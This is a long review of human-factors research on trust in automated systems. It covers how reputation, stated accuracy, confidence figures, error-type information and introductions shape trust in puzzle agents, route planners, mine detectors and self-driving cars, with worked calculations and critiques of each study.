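The robot's owners had to give up a day of their holiday to observe it, but participants in a puzzle game experiment could observe an agent while giving up almost nothing. In *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans’ Trust towards an Artificial Agent* (Becker and colleagues, 2025), 253 people played a cooperative version of Tetris with a virtual agent. They first read that the agent had a high or low reputation, and it then played well or badly regardless of what they had read. *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust* (Becker) explains that players could choose one of four pieces and place it without any time pressure, or delegate the choice of piece to the agent.

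Before the game, people put more trust in the agent with the better reputation. Once play began, the agent's skill determined how often they delegated to it and how much they trusted it afterwards. Becker found no remaining effect of reputation during or after the game.

Becker and colleagues also report that trust changed most when an agent's performance didn't match its reputation. This is hardly a separate finding, because it necessarily follows if reputation determines people's initial trust and performance determines their final trust.

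If the effect of reputation vanishes at the start of a game, the prior must be very weak. Suppose "immediately" means that reputation kept less than a tenth of its effect after five observed moves. Then m / (m + 5) is below 0.1, where m is the weight of the prior measured in observed moves, so m is below 0.56. The whole text about the agent's reputation would have counted for at most slightly more than half of one move in a puzzle game.

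Participants may have overridden the text quickly because they thought it was nearly worthless, for example if they supposed the experimenter had made it up. Or they may have given it a normal amount of weight but learned a great deal from each move, since anyone can see at a glance whether a piece fits. The speed of the override cannot distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on the weight of the report relative to the weight of an observation. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the text the same and making the agent's moves harder to judge. If reputation then lasted longer, the informative moves were responsible for the quick override. The London study gives some support to this second explanation, because the endorsement's effect lasted there when the routes were random and hard to make sense of.

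Even a strong effect of reputation on behaviour could go undetected in such a game, because reputation fully affects only the player's first decision to delegate. A count of delegations over the whole game would combine that decision with all the later ones.

The game also let players test the agent at little risk. A player could hand over one piece, watch what happened and take the next turn herself. Becker and colleagues limit their conclusion to new tools that people can explore. A dispatcher who has to send an ambulance cannot test the planner this way, and a driver first tries a self-steering car on a real motorway.

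### Reports about people last longer

Findings on trust between people are rather different. *Influence of Indirect Information on Interpersonal Trust Despite Direct Information* (Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae, 2017) reports four experiments with a trust game. On each turn, participants could keep a few dollars or hand them to a partner, who might share the proceeds or keep everything. Some partners shared on 75% of turns and others on 25%. Participants also read a short description of something the partner had done to someone else, such as stealing from a tip jar. The descriptions did not help predict whether a partner would share, because each kind was paired equally often with generous and ungenerous partners.

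In Study 2, 45 students read each description once and then had 20 exchanges with each of six partners. They handed over their money on 70% of turns with generous partners and 35% with ungenerous ones, so they learned from experience. But the descriptions also affected their choices. They handed over their money on 56% of turns when the partner was described as trustworthy and 45% when the partner was described as untrustworthy. This difference narrowed to seven points in the last four exchanges (55% against 48%). It was still significant in a comparison of these two descriptions alone (p = 0.03), but not in a test that also included the neutral description.

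Study 4 gave each of 232 participants just one partner, called Dave, and the description's effect lasted better than it had with six partners. This suggests that people don't rely on descriptions just because they can't keep track of six partners. In the last four exchanges, participants handed over their money 58% of the time if they had read that Dave was trustworthy and 32% of the time if they had read the opposite. Descriptions also mattered after people had formed first impressions. In Study 3, participants read the descriptions after 12 exchanges with each partner, and the descriptions still changed whom they trusted to the end of the game.

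Most of the effect came from negative descriptions. Positive and neutral ones often led to similar amounts of sharing. This may reflect a general tendency to give more weight to bad news, or the negative descriptions may just have been more striking.

The same backward calculation gives an estimate of how much weight people gave a story about Dave. In Study 1, impressions of him on a scale from 0 to 9 differed by 5.9 points between the good and bad stories before the game and by 2.7 points after 20 exchanges. This implies an m of about 17, so a single story counted for nearly as much as the entire game. In Study 2, the gap after the game was 0.7 points. If it started at about 6, as in Study 1, then m was about 3. These are crude estimates from averages, and they differ considerably, but even the lower one is several times the m for the Tetris agent's reputation.

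One explanation Ullrich and colleagues suggest is that people ignored the robot's reviews because they carried over a sensible habit from human relationships, in which we form our own opinion of a person whatever others tell us. The trust game casts doubt on this, because people there held on to what they had heard about their human partners throughout 20 exchanges with them.

What the reports were about may be a better explanation. Zarolia and colleagues found that descriptions affected sharing partly through participants' general impression of the partner. Controlling for these impressions reduced the average effect of the description from roughly 0.65 to 0.31 standard deviations. Controlling for how often participants remembered the partner sharing reduced it less, to about 0.48. Someone who steals tips has shown bad character, and a run of fair exchanges doesn't prove otherwise, since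 he may be waiting for a better opportunity. A puzzle agent has a level of skill but probably no character.

The experiments differ in other ways, however. The tip-jar story describes a particular act, whereas an endorsement gives only the number of people who endorsed. A partner who shares three times in four is also harder to judge than an agent that puts a piece in an obviously bad place. None of these experiments gave people the same report and track record for both a person and a machine, so they can't show how much of the contrast is due to the machine.

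### Reports that arrive during use

So far the report has come either before or after the user's own experience, but in a real depot the two alternate all day. The dispatcher sends a few routes, hears at lunch that a colleague's planner has sent a car into a closed tunnel, and goes back to work. In *Enabling Team of Teams* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi tested a model for this situation, the Trust Inference and Propagation model, which they had set out a few months earlier in *TIP* (2023). The model covers teams of several people and several robots, where each person learns about a robot both by working with it and by hearing about it from teammates.

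Trust again follows a Beta distribution with an average of α / (α + β). When a person works with the robot directly, at step k, the two numbers change as follows:

α(k) = α(k − 1) + s × p(k)

β(k) = β(k − 1) + f × q(k)

Here p(k) measures how far the robot succeeded and q(k) how far it failed, while s and f set how strongly this person reacts to success and failure. The invented example used the same scheme, with s and f both equal to 1.

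When the person hears about the robot from a teammate instead, the change in their trust depends on three levels of trust: the teammate's trust in the robot (r), the person's prior trust in the robot (t), and the person's trust in the teammate (c).

α(k) = α(k − 1) + s′ × c × (r − t), if r is greater than t

β(k) = β(k − 1) + f′ × c × (t − r), if r is less than t

When a teammate thinks better of the robot than the user does, that opinion counts as a partial success for the robot, and when the teammate thinks worse of it, the opinion counts as a partial failure. The user's trust changes more when the two disagree more and when the user trusts the teammate more. The parameters s′ and f′ set how strongly the user reacts to good and bad news from others.

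Suppose the dispatcher's α and β are both 5, so her trust in the planner is 0.50, and a colleague's trust in it is 0.90. She trusts the colleague at 0.80, and her s′ is 5. Then α rises by 5 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 1.6, and her trust in the planner rises to 0.57. If she trusts the colleague at only 0.20, it rises to 0.52. If she still trusts the colleague at 0.80 but hears the opinion after long experience, when α and β are both 50, it rises only to 0.51. The model reproduces the main pattern in the machine experiments, where reports count for less as experience builds up.

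Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who carried out a search and detection task with two drones. It described the participants' trust significantly better than a baseline model that used only direct experience. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the full model has more adjustable numbers. The baseline has four for each person's trust in a drone (the starting values of α and β, plus s and f), and the full model adds s′ and f′. If these two are zero, the full model becomes the baseline, so it should fit the same data at least as well even if teammates' opinions don't matter. A fairer test would fit both models to the early part of each session and compare how well they predict the rest.

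The indirect equations also behave oddly when the colleague's trust in the planner equals the dispatcher's own, because neither α nor β changes. One would expect agreement from an independent witness to make her more certain, so that the next failure shook her trust less. The opposite problem arises when the colleague is not an independent witness. Two operators who keep telling each other how much they trust a drone will drift towards a common figure even if neither has seen it fly since their first conversation, and each will treat the other's opinion as fresh evidence when it partly reflects their own. People in a depot may well behave this way, in which case a team could become confident about a system without learning anything about it.

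### Compulsory use and rare failures

Most of these experiments made it easy for experience to correct a bad reputation, because participants could not avoid the experience. The London students had to work with all four planners, including the unpopular ones. The safari-goers could not replace the robot. In the trust game, people who kept their money still saw what the partner would have done with it. Zarolia and colleagues designed the game this way so that everyone received the same evidence. They point out that outside the experiment, a bad start may end the relationship before the partner has a chance to redeem themselves.

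Lee and See expected distrust to persist because people outside the laboratory can leave a system with a bad reputation switched off. Suppose the planner is right 70% of the time, and the dispatcher with the bad report starts at α = 2 and β = 8, with a confidence of 0.50 in her own routes. If the depot makes her use the planner, her trust in it exceeds that confidence after about 15 routes, and she would then choose automatic mode herself. If nobody makes her use it and she cannot see what it would have done, her trust stays at 0.20. The planner is used from the start by her colleague with the good report, whose trust settles near 0.70.

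Another weakness is the low stakes, since no cat was ever in danger. Participants in the safari study said they had behaved much as they would in reality, but people are not always good judges of that. Ullrich and colleagues describe an example from work by Robinette and others on robots that guide people out of buildings. In computer simulations, people did not follow a robot that had already shown itself to be faulty, but in a staged emergency with real smoke and a fire alarm, people followed the robot even after seeing it fail in a demonstration, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

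The sessions were also too short to teach participants much about rare failures. By the end of the third week, the average safari-goer had checked the robot eight times and found the cat fed every time. That record is compatible, at the 95% level, with a robot that fails on up to 31% of days, even though it feels like strong evidence. Someone who had found the cat fed on all 21 days could still not rule out a failure rate of 13%.

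For a system that rarely goes wrong, other people's reports can be much better evidence than one's own experience. Suppose that a planner sends one car in 200 into a dead end. A dispatcher who has used it a hundred times has about a 61% chance of never having seen this, while a review of 5,000 journeys would include about 25 such cases. If a new dispatcher gives the review the weight that the Tetris players gave to reputation, its warning will stop influencing her within her first few routes, which will probably all go well.

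## What do users do with a stated accuracy or confidence figure?

The maker could summarize a review of 5,000 journeys, 25 of which ran into dead ends, by saying that the planner avoids dead ends 99.5% of the time. The dispatcher can compare this figure with what she knows of her own routes, so it seems more useful than a colleague's verdict. She still has to believe the figure, understand what was counted and decide what it implies for the car that is waiting now.

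### What the figure counts

Experimenters have given users several kinds of figure. Overall accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. Error rates show which kind of mistake it tends to make. A confidence figure is the system's own estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right.

An invented example shows why overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose the planner also warns of blocked roads, and its maker tests two versions on the same 1,000 roads, 200 of which are blocked.

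| | Road blocked | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Version A warns | 190 | 90 |
| Version A stays silent | 10 | 710 |
| Version B warns | 120 | 20 |
| Version B stays silent | 80 | 780 |

Suppose two versions of a system that warns of blocked roads each check 1,000 roads and are right about 900. The maker can truthfully advertise either as 90% accurate. But version A makes 90 false alarms (warnings about clear roads) and 10 misses (blocked roads with no warning), while version B makes 20 false alarms and 80 misses. Version A warns more readily, a tendency researchers call response bias.

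The dispatcher should use the two versions differently, but she can't work out how from the 90% figure alone. When version A gives no warning, she can send the car, because the road is blocked in only 10 of those 720 cases. She should double-check its warnings, because about a third of them are false. With version B, only one warning in seven is false, but the road is blocked about one in eleven times that it gives no warning.

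### How long a stated accuracy lasts

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015) told each participant that an automated system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Its actual reliability was 75%. Participants then carried out two tasks at once with the system, over two days in one experiment and four days in the other.

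At first, people expected the automation to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90% no longer differed significantly from its true reliability of 75%. Those who had heard 60% still underestimated its reliability at the end of both experiments, after four days.

The simple Beta scheme, which treats a report as a number of imagined trials, doesn't predict this. If people give both figures the same weight, a claim 15 points too high should fade as fast as one 15 points too low. One possible explanation is that people weigh failures more heavily than successes. If one failure counts as much as one and a half successes, someone watching a machine that is right 75% of the time will settle on an estimate of about 67%. Their estimate will pass through the correct figure if they started at 90%, but never reach it if they started at 60%. This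 fits the observation in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that the false figures had little effect on how people used the automation. Use mostly stayed the same or increased with experience. This is surprising, because *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that an aid may do more harm than good when its reliability is below roughly 70–75%, so anyone who believed the 60% figure had a good reason to ignore the automation. Perhaps people used it anyway because they had a second task and even a poor aid saved them some effort.

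*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports a clearer effect on behaviour. Its 1,994 online participants read profiles of real speed daters and predicted whether each one would want to see their date again. They then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their own. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. After 20 of the 40 predictions, everyone was told that the model had been right on 80% of them so far.

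Before this feedback, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others did. A figure of 60% or 70% had much the same effect as no figure, perhaps because people who hear nothing assume that a model is about that good. After the feedback, the stated figure still mattered, but much less. The share of variance it explained in how often people switched to the model's answer fell from 6.1% to 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

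These percentages give a rough idea of how much weight people gave the stated figure. Explained variance depends on the square of the differences between groups, so a fall from 6.1% to 1.4% means the differences shrank to a little under half their original size. In the Beta scheme, a report that keeps this much of its effect after 20 trials carries as much weight as about 18 trials. The same calculation gives about 16 trials for how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and about 14 for self-reported trust. The Tetris players gave much less weight to an agent's reputation.

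It is sensible for users to suspect that a test result may not carry over to their own work. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 other speed daters, though they told participants only that the data set was large. If the new cases had been like the old ones, the stated accuracy would have deserved more weight than participants gave it, and 20 more results should hardly have changed anyone's mind. But although each of the four stated figures was true of a different model, the experimenters had chosen cases on which all four models made the same predictions, so the difference between 60% and 95% had no bearing on what participants saw.

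In a second experiment, 757 people heard that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and later learned that it had been right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still made a clear difference after the perfect record, but its effect was no longer significant after the poor one.

Getting 11 out of 20 right should have discredited the 90% claim about as much as getting all 20 right discredited the 60% claim. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer right, and one that is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting all 20 right. Yet people who had heard the 60% figure continued to follow a flawless model less often than people who had heard the 90% figure. This resembles the lasting effect of the 60% figure in the study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers.

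The evidence for this asymmetry is not conclusive, however. The poor and perfect records came from different sets of speed dates, so Yin and colleagues could not compare them directly. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, they widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%, and the difference mattered even after a record of 55%. An inflated claim may therefore still have had an effect in the second experiment, but one too small to detect.

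People also seem to have compared the model's record with their own. An exploratory analysis of the first two experiments suggested that participants trusted the model more after the feedback if it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Lee and Moray found that operators of the juice plant made a similar comparison between their trust in the system and their self-confidence. So an accuracy figure can affect two users differently, even if they believe it equally, because one of them is better at the task.

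Participants in these experiments received feedback as a number on a screen and did not learn whether any particular prediction was right, so they were comparing one description of the model with another. Learning a success rate from one outcome at a time may have a different effect. In research on gambles, people tend to give rare outcomes more weight when they read the odds than when they learn them through repeated draws. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) compares people who read how reliable phishing warnings are with people who find out by using them. These warnings alert people to fraudulent messages or websites. If the pattern from gambling carries over, a dispatcher who reads that one route in 200 leads to a dead end will be more careful than one who has met a single dead end in 200 routes.

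### Telling users which mistakes to expect

Naval software that searches sonar images for mines is normally set to allow more false alarms so that it misses fewer mines, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Operators therefore see many false alarms and may lose faith in the software or start to ignore it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it helps to tell people about the false alarms in advance.

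Seventy people from a university community searched two blocks of 100 sonar images for mines. Half of the images contained one. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At the low setting, it raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines per block. At the high setting, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5, so it was right on 83 of 100 images at both settings. Before each block, one group heard which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect, and the other group did not.

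The informed group trusted the aid more, F(1, 68) = 4.37, p = 0.04, a modest effect that accounts for about 6% of the variance. Neither group trusted the aid significantly less at the high setting, which was appropriate because its overall accuracy was the same.

Reliance also differed between the groups. The researchers gave each participant a response-bias score, where lower scores mean a greater readiness to report a mine. In the uninformed group, the average fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high setting, meaning that participants reported mines more readily when the software did. In the informed group, it barely moved, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues regard the uninformed group's shift as undesirable because the proportion of images with mines had not changed.

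It is less clear whether the informed group relied on the aid more appropriately. They were no better at telling mines from other objects. Both groups were reluctant to report mines (a score of zero would mean no leaning either way), and the uninformed group's shift brought them closer to neutral. That shift may even be safer when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The aid also did little to improve participants' accuracy. They were right on 81% of images with the low setting and 82% with the high one. The software alone would have scored 83%, and participants scored 84% in their second block without the aid. The information raised trust in an aid that seems not to have improved accuracy once people had some practice.

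The information may also have been wrong. According to the published script, participants at the high setting heard that the software would raise a false alarm on 24% of trials. It actually did so on 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all trials. The script also reads as if the high setting might detect fewer mines, although it detected more. If participants heard this version, a partly false account of the software's mistakes was enough to raise their trust.

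### The same counts in a different form

The slip in the mine script is easy to make because percentages look the same whatever they are percentages of. Version A of the planner catches 190 of 200 blocked roads, so its hit rate is 95%. But only 190 of its 280 warnings are right, so the chance that a road is blocked when the planner gives a warning is 68%. Researchers call this second figure a predictive value. The dispatcher needs it because she sees the warning before she knows whether the road is blocked.

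The gap widens when the event is rare. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of dangerous bags and 95% of safe ones, when one bag in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 10,000 bags, it will raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms will be real. An officer who has heard "95%" may well expect nearly all of the alarms to be real.

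Du and colleagues tested whether the form of the figure matters. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a screen while looking for people in drone photographs. They could see the display for only one task at a time. An automatic detector gave a spoken "Danger" alert when it recognised a person and was otherwise silent. Each student worked with a weaker and a better version of it.

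One group received the detector's overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes for which it gave no alarm). Before they began, all three groups had to calculate their kind of figure from an example. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often participants accepted the absence of an alarm without looking at the photographs.

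| Figure given | Trust in weaker detector | Silences accepted | Trust in better detector | Silences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53 | 47% | 77 | 80% |
| Predictive values | 53 | 84% | 72 | 91% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 59 | 38% | 70 | 60% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the three forms of the figure, but the form had a large effect on how people treated the detector's silence. With the weaker detector, people who knew the predictive values accepted more than twice as many silences as those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates, a difference that measuring trust alone would have missed.

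For the weaker detector, people in the predictive-values group knew that a silence was right 92% of the time. Those in the third group knew that the detector caught 87% of threats and stayed silent on 69% of harmless scenes. To work out how often a silence was right, they also needed to know how common threats were, and nobody told them. The third group's total scores were lower than the other two groups', mainly because people in it spent too much time checking photographs and let the circle drift.

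The best policy was probably to accept every silence. Du and colleagues instead treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of acceptance, so that people should accept 92% of silences and check the other 8%. This is not quite right, because people can't tell which silences are wrong, and if one isn't worth checking, neither is another that looks just like it. For the weaker detector, a check could gain at most 5 points in about 8% of cases, or 0.4 points on average, and it took time away from a tracking task worth up to 10 points. The predictive-values group came closest to the ideal by either standard.

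The figures had no significant effect on how people responded to alarms. All three groups checked the photographs after an alarm far more often than they needed to. Some participants said they found the tracking task boring and preferred to look at the pictures, and no figure about the detector would have changed that.

### Confidence in a single case

A predictive value is still the same for every warning. The dispatcher could do better if she knew which warnings to doubt, and a confidence figure for each one might help her judge. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people trusted a model's predictions more when its confidence was high. Appropriate reliance requires trust to vary in this way, as long as the model is right more often when its confidence is high.

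Showing users an aid's confidence made no detectable difference in a ship-steering task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. An aid called Caskade recommended a turn, and half of the students also saw its confidence in that recommendation. Those students rated their trust at 7.24 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.10 for the others (p = 0.23), and followed 75.3% of the recommended turns, compared with 72.2%.

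The trust result is imprecise because there were so few students. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of about 0.6. The display could therefore have reduced trust substantially without the test detecting it, but a large increase is much less likely. The display also did not help people spot bad advice. Those who saw it followed 61% of the wrong recommendations and the others followed 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

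The display may have helped so little because of the figures it showed. The students faced encounters at three levels of difficulty, and the aid made more mistakes on the harder ones.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

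The aid's true accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15. Users compare the aid with themselves, so a student who thinks she is right 60% of the time should follow every recommendation, and one who thinks she is right 85% of the time should follow none. The stated figures could change the decisions only of students whose self-confidence lay between 65% and 80%. If the display had shown the true values, a student at 85% would have learned to follow the aid in easy encounters, and one at 60% would have had a reason to overrule it in hard ones.

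Students also followed the aid less in harder encounters, whether or not they saw the display. They could see how close the ships would come, and a score after each turn showed how well the turn had gone, so the confidence figure told them little they could not work out themselves. It might be more useful where the user cannot judge how hard a case is. For example, the dispatcher can see that a route crosses the city centre, but not that the planner's traffic data for the bridge are three hours old.

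### When the confidence figure is wrong

The ship-steering aid at least reported lower confidence for harder cases. A confidence figure can be too high or too low, as when a system reports 90% for answers that are right only 60% of the time. It can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones, even if its average is correct. The usual standard is statistical calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be right.

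Rechkemmer and Yin studied how users respond when a model's confidence scores don't match its accuracy. They gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used and showed a confidence score beside each prediction. In one half of the experiment, the model was right in 55% of the first 20 cases. Some participants saw these predictions with scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw the same predictions with scores between 80% and 100%. For the second group, every score was at least 25 percentage points above the model's accuracy in those cases.

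People partly believed the inflated scores, judging the predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct. But they didn't report more trust in the model, and they followed it only slightly more often, a difference that may well have been due to chance. Hearing that the model's overall accuracy was 90% instead of 60% made people judge the predictions only 2.7 points more likely to be correct, but it clearly raised self-reported trust and made them somewhat more likely to switch to the model's answer.

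Participants' belief in the model changed, but their choices hardly did. This makes sense because an inflated score, like a good review, changes a choice only when it raises a participant's belief in the model above her belief in herself.

After people learned how the model did in the first 20 cases, this record affected their trust and choices more than the confidence scores did. The scores still affected how likely people thought each prediction was to be right. So a poor record can limit the harm from inflated confidence if users find out about the record.

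People may be more easily misled by false confidence when a model has a good record. Before the feedback, higher scores raised people's belief more when they had been told the model was 90% accurate than when they had been told 60%. Taking a more accurate model's confidence more seriously is reasonable, but good overall accuracy does not guarantee good confidence scores. Only one of the four models that Rechkemmer and Yin trained for their experiment had scores that clearly tended to be higher when its predictions were right. For the other three, the correlations between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 and were not significant over the 40 cases, so the scores would have given users little help in deciding which predictions to reject.

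All four were conventional classifiers, which calculate a probability for each possible answer. A language model can also write "I am 90% sure" in a reply, but that figure is generated text and may not match any calculated probability. A user would have to check it like any other confidence figure, by counting how often answers marked 90% are right.

Few users will see enough outcomes to check a stated confidence figure. Suppose a route planner marks every route as 90% certain but is right only 75% of the time. After ten routes, there is about a one in four chance that at least nine have gone well, which would give a dispatcher no reason to doubt the figure. If she sees three failures, she may put them down to bad luck, because a planner that is right 90% of the time will still fail on at least three of ten routes about 7% of the time.

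## How do introductions, product names and labels shape trust before first use?

A driver whose new car can steer itself hears about the system from the dealer, sees its name on the button that switches it on, and perhaps reads a leaflet that calls it intelligent. These all give her an idea of what the system can do and how closely she has to watch it, even if she never sees a confidence figure.

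Researchers have tested introductions mainly in driving simulators and labels mainly in online questionnaires. Only the simulators can record where a driver looks and when she takes the wheel.

### When the car asks the driver to take over

Most of this research uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road and step in if something goes wrong. At Level 3, which engineers call conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may read or play a game. She must take the wheel back when the car sends a take-over request, usually a sound and a symbol on the display.

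A car normally issues a take-over request when it reaches a limit its designers knew about, for example when it is about to leave the motorway. A malfunction is a sudden fault under conditions the car should be able to handle, such as a sensor misreading a reflection.

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had seven seconds to take over, enough time for a car at 120 km/h to travel 233 metres. The experimenters had told the drivers that they didn't need to monitor the car, but also that it could not handle everything and would warn them when it needed help. After three take-overs in about twenty minutes, the drivers thought less of the car's safety advantages but trusted it more, perhaps because it had warned them as the experimenters said it would.

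Trust can affect whether the driver of such a car switches the automation on, how much she watches the road, and whether she overrides the automation when it is working properly without her help. How quickly she responds to a request to take over depends partly on what she was doing when it came.

### Two introductions to the same car

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tested whether an introduction changes what drivers do in a Level 3 car. Forty people drove for 17 minutes on a simulated motorway. Half had received an introduction meant to promote trust, and half had received one meant to lower it. According to a summary by the company Realtime Technologies, *Human Factors Research*, the introductions were nearly identical, except that one reminded drivers of the benefits of automated driving and the other of what could go wrong.

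The drive included three situations. In the first and third, nothing dangerous happened and drivers could choose whether to take over. In the second, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. Between these situations the drivers had another task, and the researchers recorded where the drivers looked.

Drivers who had received the trust-promoting introduction reported more trust than the other drivers, a difference of medium size. They looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. In the emergency, they took over 1.15 seconds later on average, which is 38 metres at 120 km/h. Their minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if the car keeps its speed) was 0.93 seconds shorter on average. Six of the 20 drivers who had received this introduction hit the obstacle, compared with none of the other 20.

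If the introductions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in collision rates runs from about 8 to 52 percentage points.

Published accounts differ on which group of drivers made more optional take-overs. In the abstract by Körber and colleagues, drivers given the trust-promoting introduction had 3.65 times higher odds of overruling the car in the first situation, and 5 times higher odds in the third. Realtime Technologies reports instead that drivers given the trust-lowering introduction took control 2.5 times as often. These figures could well describe the same data with the groups swapped in one account, since odds and frequencies give different ratios. If 10 of 20 drivers in one group and 4 of 20 in the other had overruled the car, for example,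 the first group would have done so 2.5 times as often, with odds 4 times as high. The company's version fits the other results better, since one would expect drivers who trust the car less and watch the road more to intervene more often.

The collisions may have happened because drivers didn't expect to take over, rather than because they trusted the car more. An introduction that covers what can go wrong lowers trust, but it also reminds drivers that they may have to take over. Someone who thinks highly of the car but expects to have to take over might respond just as fast as a sceptic. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give everyone the same facts about take-overs and vary only the praise.

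Some evidence links higher trust to less careful supervision. In a driving simulator, people who reported more trust looked at the road less. In a test-track experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour before the vehicle ahead pulled aside and revealed an obstacle. Those with high trust generally responded later than the others or not at all, and everyone who crashed was in this group. But the experimenters didn't assign people to high or low trust, so the trusting drivers may have differed in other ways.

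Körber and colleagues also had no group with a neutral introduction, so their study can't show whether the warnings prevented collisions or the praise caused them. The warnings would explain the difference if drivers with a neutral introduction crashed as often as those who heard about the benefits, and the praise would explain it if they did not crash at all. A carmaker would need to know which, because it should add warnings in the first case and drop the praise in the second.

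The results also don't show that the wary drivers' trust was better calibrated. They faced an emergency within 17 minutes, and constant watching is clearly worthwhile when emergencies are that frequent. But if a real car needed an emergency take-over once in 500 hours, a driver who watched the road throughout would give up 500 hours in which she could have been reading, to respond about a second sooner once. She may still be right to watch, since that second could save her life, but the simulator results can't settle whether she is.

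### Warning drivers about a fault

An introduction can also describe a particular fault in advance. Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University tested this in 2019 in the second of two simulator experiments. The first measured how trust changes when something goes wrong. Thirty-one people drove a car that could overtake by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet, and repeatedly rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after a take-over request and soon returned to 5.52. About half of the participants then experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and then recovered to 5.74.

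Trust fell after another take-over request near the end of the drive and did not recover, going from 5.86 at the last rating before the request to 5.27 at the end of the experiment. Kraus and colleagues leave open whether repeated requests do lasting damage or whether people just needed more time.

In the second experiment, 47 people drove a similar car. Some were told beforehand that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, can produce reflections that interfere with the sensors. They were also told in detail what the car does when this happens, and experienced a malfunction during practice. The others were told only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Roughly half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive.

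| | Trust before the malfunction | Right after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Warned, malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Not warned, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Warned, no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

(The last two rows show ratings at the same points in the drive.)

Kraus and colleagues conclude that the warning prevented the temporary fall in trust. They tested each group separately for a dip followed by a recovery, and found one among unwarned drivers who met a malfunction (p = 0.04) but not among warned ones (p = 0.20). As with the two route-planner experiments on endorsement, this doesn't show that the groups differ. A rough direct comparison using the published figures gives a difference of about 1.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.14). With 11 or 12 people in each of these groups, the experiment was unlikely to give a clear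 answer.

The ratings in the table are also noisy. Trust dipped more among the warned drivers who had no malfunction than among those who had one. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the longer questionnaire at that point may have made people more critical.

Warned drivers had both heard an explanation and seen the car malfunction in practice, so it is unclear which of these protected their trust. The explanation seems to have mattered, because everyone in the first experiment had also seen a malfunction during practice, but without hearing why it happened, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points at the next malfunction. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the game on the tablet.

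The second experiment had no take-over requests, so its evidence on warnings covers only malfunctions. Both experiments measured trust only with questionnaires, so we can't tell whether the warned drivers watched the road more or less than the others. Kraus and colleagues recommend adding measures of behaviour.

Hearing about possible faults did not clearly lower people's trust before the main drive. Average trust was 5.19 among people who had heard the full account and 5.33 among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 0.7 points, so this is only weak reassurance for a carmaker who worries that honesty will scare off buyers.

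The warning may have changed how drivers interpreted the fault. If it had simply led them to expect more faults, it should have lowered their initial trust. A driver who sees the car stop suddenly for no apparent reason may not know what it will do next, but one who knows about reflections and the safe mode sees it doing what its designers intended. Steady trust after the malfunction is reasonable in that case, but less so if the explanation merely reassured drivers about a car that malfunctions too often. Ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these happened. By the end of the drive, the warned and unwarned drivers who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about equally (5.90 and 5.96).

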